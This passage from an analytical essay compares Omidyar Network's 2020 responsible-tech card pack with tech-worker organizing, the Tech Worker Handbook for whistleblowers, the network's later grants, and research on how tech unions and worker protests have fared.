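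For that situation, Wong and colleagues suggest power-mapping exercises, in which people work out who makes a decision and who can influence that person. They also want toolkits to support collective action, including unions and walkouts. The pack leaves this out, and how much that matters depends on the company. In a start-up of six people, everyone knows who decides, and an engineer can talk to the founder directly. But the pack is also for mid-sized companies, where an engineer may not know which of several managers could delay a launch.

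In its UN playbook, Thoughtworks cites *MIT Technology Review* research in which 52% of respondents called senior managers' lack of awareness the biggest hurdle to adopting responsible technology. The Field Guide's advice suits that problem well, because an unaware manager may change course once somebody explains the harm. A manager who knew about the harm and approved the feature anyway is harder to persuade.

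## How does the pack relate to tech-worker organizing, and what tools followed?

By 2020, some technology workers had moved from trying to convince managers to putting pressure on them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The next year, more than 1,500 Amazon workers walked out to push the company to reduce its carbon footprint. The week the pack came out, Drinkwater told Tepper that she was "pretty excited by the wave of interest in worker power".

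### Persuasion and pressure

The pack helps a worker persuade her colleagues, partly in business terms, and Drinkwater wanted it to "ignite change through dialogue". A petition or walkout can get even a manager who disagrees to back down, because it makes his decision harder to maintain. In 2018, 20,000 Google employees walked out over sexual harassment. The magazine *Logic* called this the labor movement's oldest tactic, withholding work to put pressure on management. The number of participants matters more here than the quality of the argument. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, observes that a company can easily replace two protesters but would struggle to replace 2,000.

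In her *WIRED* article, Pardes doubted that persuasion would be enough when ethics conflicts with profit, or when a marginalized worker speaks up alone. Wong and colleagues later found the same neglect of workplace power in most of the toolkits they studied. Timnit Gebru's case supports Pardes's doubt. Drinkwater and Williams (2021) write in *Omidyar Network applauds tech employees who are demanding a voice through unionization* that Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and had spoken out on behalf of minority employees. She lost her job in December 2020 after a disagreement over her team's research, although Google said she had resigned. If someone whose job was AI ethics could not win such an argument, a junior designer using the pack has little reason to expect to win one.

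Persuasion and pressure depend on each other. A manager has more reason to believe Drinkwater's warning about losing talented people after reading about walkouts at Google and Amazon. Organizers also need to be good at persuasion. An engineer interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) said that unions are really built through one-on-one conversations, a skill software engineers don't learn on the job. The Field Guide's chapter on finding allies could give them some practice.

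The two methods also suit different decisions. Organizing suits issues that can rally thousands of people, such as a military contract. Hardly anyone will walk out over how long a messaging app keeps location data, but a team can settle that in an afternoon if somebody raises it.

### What Omidyar Network paid for

Omidyar Network funded both approaches. In her June 2020 case for investing in the "responsible tech worker", Drinkwater said workers could push back through Coworker, which helps employees organize. She also announced a grant to the Trust and Safety Professional Association. Trust and safety staff handle fraud and decide what people may post on a platform, and she thought companies had long undervalued them.

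The association, which isn't a union, launched the same day, 17 June. TSPA's *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (2020) lists Facebook, Google, Airbnb and Pinterest among the founding supporters, alongside Omidyar Network, and includes a promise not to lobby on their behalf. Only individuals, including contract staff, can join, a rule Drinkwater considered crucial to the association's independence. A content moderator could use the association to meet people with the same job elsewhere and to find common standards to cite when arguing with her manager. It seems unlikely to lead a protest against the companies that backed its launch.

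Coworker was closer to the protests. Omidyar Network wrote in early 2021 that it had helped launch Coworker's Solidarity Fund in 2020. Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Worker Funds* traces the idea to tech workers who had seen or suffered retaliation and asked Coworker in 2019 for a way to support each other. The fund started a pilot in December 2020 and gave out $130,000 in 50 stipends in 2021. Software engineers, warehouse staff and app-based workers used the money for legal fees, training and organizing materials. A $2,500 stipend can pay for a first legal bill or a phone that the employer can't monitor, though it won't replace an engineer's salary for long.

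The firm expressed its most explicit support for unions in the article by Drinkwater and Tracy Williams, who worked on its program to reform capitalism. When they published it on 21 January 2021, nearly 6,000 workers at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, were about to vote on joining a union. At Google, several hundred employees had formed the Alphabet Workers Union on 4 January, and more than 500 others had since joined. Drinkwater and Williams wrote that Omidyar Network "stands in solidarity" with such workers, and argued that stronger workers were an essential counterweight to dominant corporations. They also described the firm's efforts to give tech workers tools and space for asking thoughtful questions, which they evidently saw as compatible with supporting unions.

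The Google union had much the same aim as the pack. Its members said they would use their power to "control what we work on and how it is used". But Sum and colleagues explain that it is a minority union, which means workers can join even if most of their colleagues don't, but the union can't negotiate a collective contract. They also note that Amazon's first officially recognized union came later, at a different warehouse, in New York.

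Omidyar Network ran a separate program on worker power, aimed at people on low and middle wages. By 2022, it had put $8 million into 20 organizations and initiatives and planned to spend another $16 million over four years. People consulted during a review of the program cautioned against focusing too narrowly on new organizing models, which had so far gained little traction.

### The Tech Worker Handbook

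In early 2021, Drinkwater and her colleague Aniyia Williams hosted two online sessions in a series called The Tech We Want. The first, on 9 February, was about whistleblowing (disclosing wrongdoing at one's employer to regulators, journalists or the public). The second, on 16 March, was about the tech labor movement. The slides for the sessions, Omidyar Network's *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021) and *The Tech Worker Labor Movement* (2021), both include the statement that change "will not come from executives but from workers stepping into their power". This is striking because the firm had released a guide to winning support from managers seven months earlier.

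The guest in February was Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked on public policy at Google, Facebook and Pinterest and had publicly accused Pinterest of racial and pay discrimination. She presented a plan to provide guides for people considering whistleblowing and money for those who had lost their jobs over it, for example to pay for therapy or health insurance. Omidyar Network was still working out the financial support at the time.

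She also discussed a California bill, the Silenced No More Act, which a state senator had introduced the day before. Technology companies often have employees sign non-disclosure agreements, and Ozoma's slides describe enforcement of those agreements as the main legal threat to tech whistleblowers. The bill became law that October. According to *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths* (Hendrix, 2021), it stops companies from using such agreements to silence employees about illegal harassment and discrimination. It would have helped somebody in Ozoma's position, but an employee who wants to reveal that a product is addictive would have to look for protection in other laws.

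The guides came out on 6 October 2021 as the Tech Worker Handbook, a free website. Ozoma created it and Omidyar Network paid for it, according to Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*. The legal guide drew on months of interviews with lawyers and with whistleblowers from companies such as Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing start-up, according to The Signals Network's *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*. Other groups with experience of such cases contributed the remaining three guides.

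| Guide | Contributor | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | The Signals Network | Legal questions before, during and after speaking out |
| Media | Lioness, which helps workers tell their stories publicly | What it means to talk to a reporter "on background", and how to keep control of one's story |
| Security | Matt Mitchell and Elite Strategy Global | What to do when the employer owns or manages all of one's devices, and how to handle private investigators |
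| Stories | Whistleblowing International Network | Whistleblowers' experiences in their own words |

Ozoma's *The Tech Worker Handbook* is for everyone who works for a technology company, including custodians and warehouse staff. She hopes it will better prepare people who take the risk of whistleblowing, but stresses that it is neither a set of instructions nor a call to blow the whistle.

Unlike the pack, which helps a team discuss what a product might do to other people, the handbook is for one person who may already know what the product does and has to consider what the company might do to her. Suppose the invented messaging team had kept its users' location histories, and an engineer later found that the company was selling them. She would learn nothing new from the Surveillance card. She would need to know whether to call a lawyer before a reporter, and whether her work laptop records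 what she reads.

The handbook also does little to improve a product directly. A disclosure can lead a regulator or the public to demand changes, but usually after the harm has happened. Ozoma wanted whistleblowers to be less isolated, but whistleblowing is still an individual decision, whereas union drives and team workshops are group efforts.

### Were there later tools for product design?

Omidyar Network does not seem to have released another edition of the pack or any other product-design toolkit of its own, including one for generative AI. The closest thing to a successor is "Responsible Design for Digital Communities", a project it funded. Mozilla Foundation announced the project, by its former fellow Caroline Sinders, during the pandemic, when schools, weddings and protests had moved onto software such as Zoom. Sinders wrote for organizers, designers and developers who wanted to build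 better online spaces. The subject is narrower than the pack's, and it isn't clear which came first.

The Tech We Want grew from a series of talks into a four-year, $8 million program. Omidyar Network chose 15 "Luminaries" for 2022–2023 to develop a shared vision of technology companies with patient investors, shared ownership and sustainable growth. The group included Ozoma, as well as founders of cooperatives and critics of the industry. The program addressed start-ups' dependence on venture capital, a problem Drinkwater had written about in 2018. A deck of cards could not solve that problem, so paying people to build other kinds of companies was a reasonable next step, though a slow one.

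Intention 2 Impact's *Learning from the Process and Outcomes of Funding Collective Action* describes an evaluation of the program that ended in March 2025. The evaluators interviewed grantees, partners and staff and wrote recommendations for other funders, but produced nothing that people designing a product could use directly.

The firm's work on generative AI also consisted mainly of grants. In December 2023, it announced an initial $30 million for organizations working on the technology's responsible development (Omidyar Network, 2023). *Philanthropy as Risk Capital* (Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela, 2025) combines early lessons from those grants with the evaluation of The Tech We Want and consultations with 29 outsiders. It advises foundations to share what they learn and create conditions in which others can act.

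In early 2026 Omidyar Network narrowed its mission to AI. Fine Day Radio reports that Michele Jawando, the civil rights attorney who leads the firm, wants to amplify workers' views across philanthropy. However, the only cards Omidyar Network offers a team adding a chatbot to its product are still those from 2020. The team would have to write its own prompts about invented facts or users who confide in the chatbot, and could start with the pack's blank card.

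### Can workers force companies to change?

Omidyar Network's bet on workers was plausible in early 2021, though the firm knew it might fail. When it introduced The Tech We Want, it wrote that the protests of 2020 had so far produced "short-term visibility and gains that are easily lost", and blamed a lack of knowledge, planning and coordination. Workers seemed to agree. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022), they turned in 2021 from open letters to unions, which take much longer to build. Twelve tech-worker unions formed that year.

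Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organizers from 28 American workplaces, for about 90 minutes each, on how their organizing had gone. Some had won higher pay, better healthcare, more job security or limits on intrusive monitoring of staff. Many also valued the friendships and organizing experience they had gained, which they took to later jobs.

Tech-worker organizers suffered severe losses. One company shut down its internal chat for several weeks after it discovered union activity, so organizers couldn't tell who still worked there during a round of layoffs. At another, the union dissolved after management offered every employee a payment to leave and most accepted. Workers on H-1B visas, whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer, had to be careful about showing support. Some people won back pay for unjust firings, but one organizer pointed out that the penalty was tiny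 compared with what the company made in a year.

These interviews are good evidence of how companies fight unions, but a poor guide to how often the unions win. Sum and colleagues found participants through social media, personal contacts, a Slack channel for tech workers and an organizing conference, methods that favor committed activists. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. Few participants were warehouse or gig workers.

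The gains that Sum and colleagues list are all improvements for employees, and none is a change to a product, which may be the study's most important finding for the pack's purposes. Many organizers did want a say over military, policing and climate-related work, and one data worker was horrified to realize they might have helped train AI weapons. But most campaigns put pay and job security first, especially those led by the workers with the least secure jobs. Only one contract in the study deals directly with how software treats people. It belongs to a nurses' union, which had secured transparency about algorithms. Nurses have to work with such software, which perhaps gave them a stronger reason to bargain over it than the engineers who write it had.

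Abdalla deals more directly with whether protests change what companies build. He argues that worker activism used to get quick results, such as the end of Google's part in Project Maven and the cancellation of Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. He says such successes have since become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more against activists and sign contracts that bar cancellation in response to worker pressure.

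To measure the activism, Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for reports about workers at Google and Microsoft. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions. Leaks to the media and quiet internal protests such as petitions were the most common, with 33 each, followed by lawsuits, with 25. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell.

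That decline doesn't prove his claim about success, because he counted workers' actions, not their results. Workers could be afraid to act, or newspapers could just be covering them less, as Abdalla acknowledges. Two companies also can't represent the whole industry, and new unions were forming elsewhere. His case for declining success rests on the early victories and reported changes in company tactics. Interviews by Sum and colleagues support his point about retaliation, but nobody seems to have counted how many protests succeeded in each period.

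The largest group of actions, 43, concerned pay, benefits and employment status. Another 24 were about diversity or identity, and 15 were about sexual harassment. Protests against war or in support of Palestinians made up 22, about one in seven. Most of the reported activism was about how the companies treated their own workers, so a growing labor movement won't automatically take up addictive design or data collection.

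If Abdalla is right about the contract clauses, timing matters more than it did in 2018. Employees have to object while a deal is still under discussion, because a petition comes too late once the company has signed such a contract. This strengthens the pack's case for raising problems early, but a product team may not learn about the deal until after it is signed.

Start-ups, the pack's main audience, are also especially hard to organize. One organizer told Sum and colleagues that venture investors' agreements required company leaders to attest that there was no union activity. After the union campaign at that start-up became public, the company lost its funding, and managers warned staff that a vote for the union would probably put the company out of business. An engineer there might get further with the pack's cards, at least for changes that cost the investors little. At a company the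 size of Google, a single team's conversation can't stop a military contract, and the petition against Project Maven remains one of the few cases in which employees stopped one.
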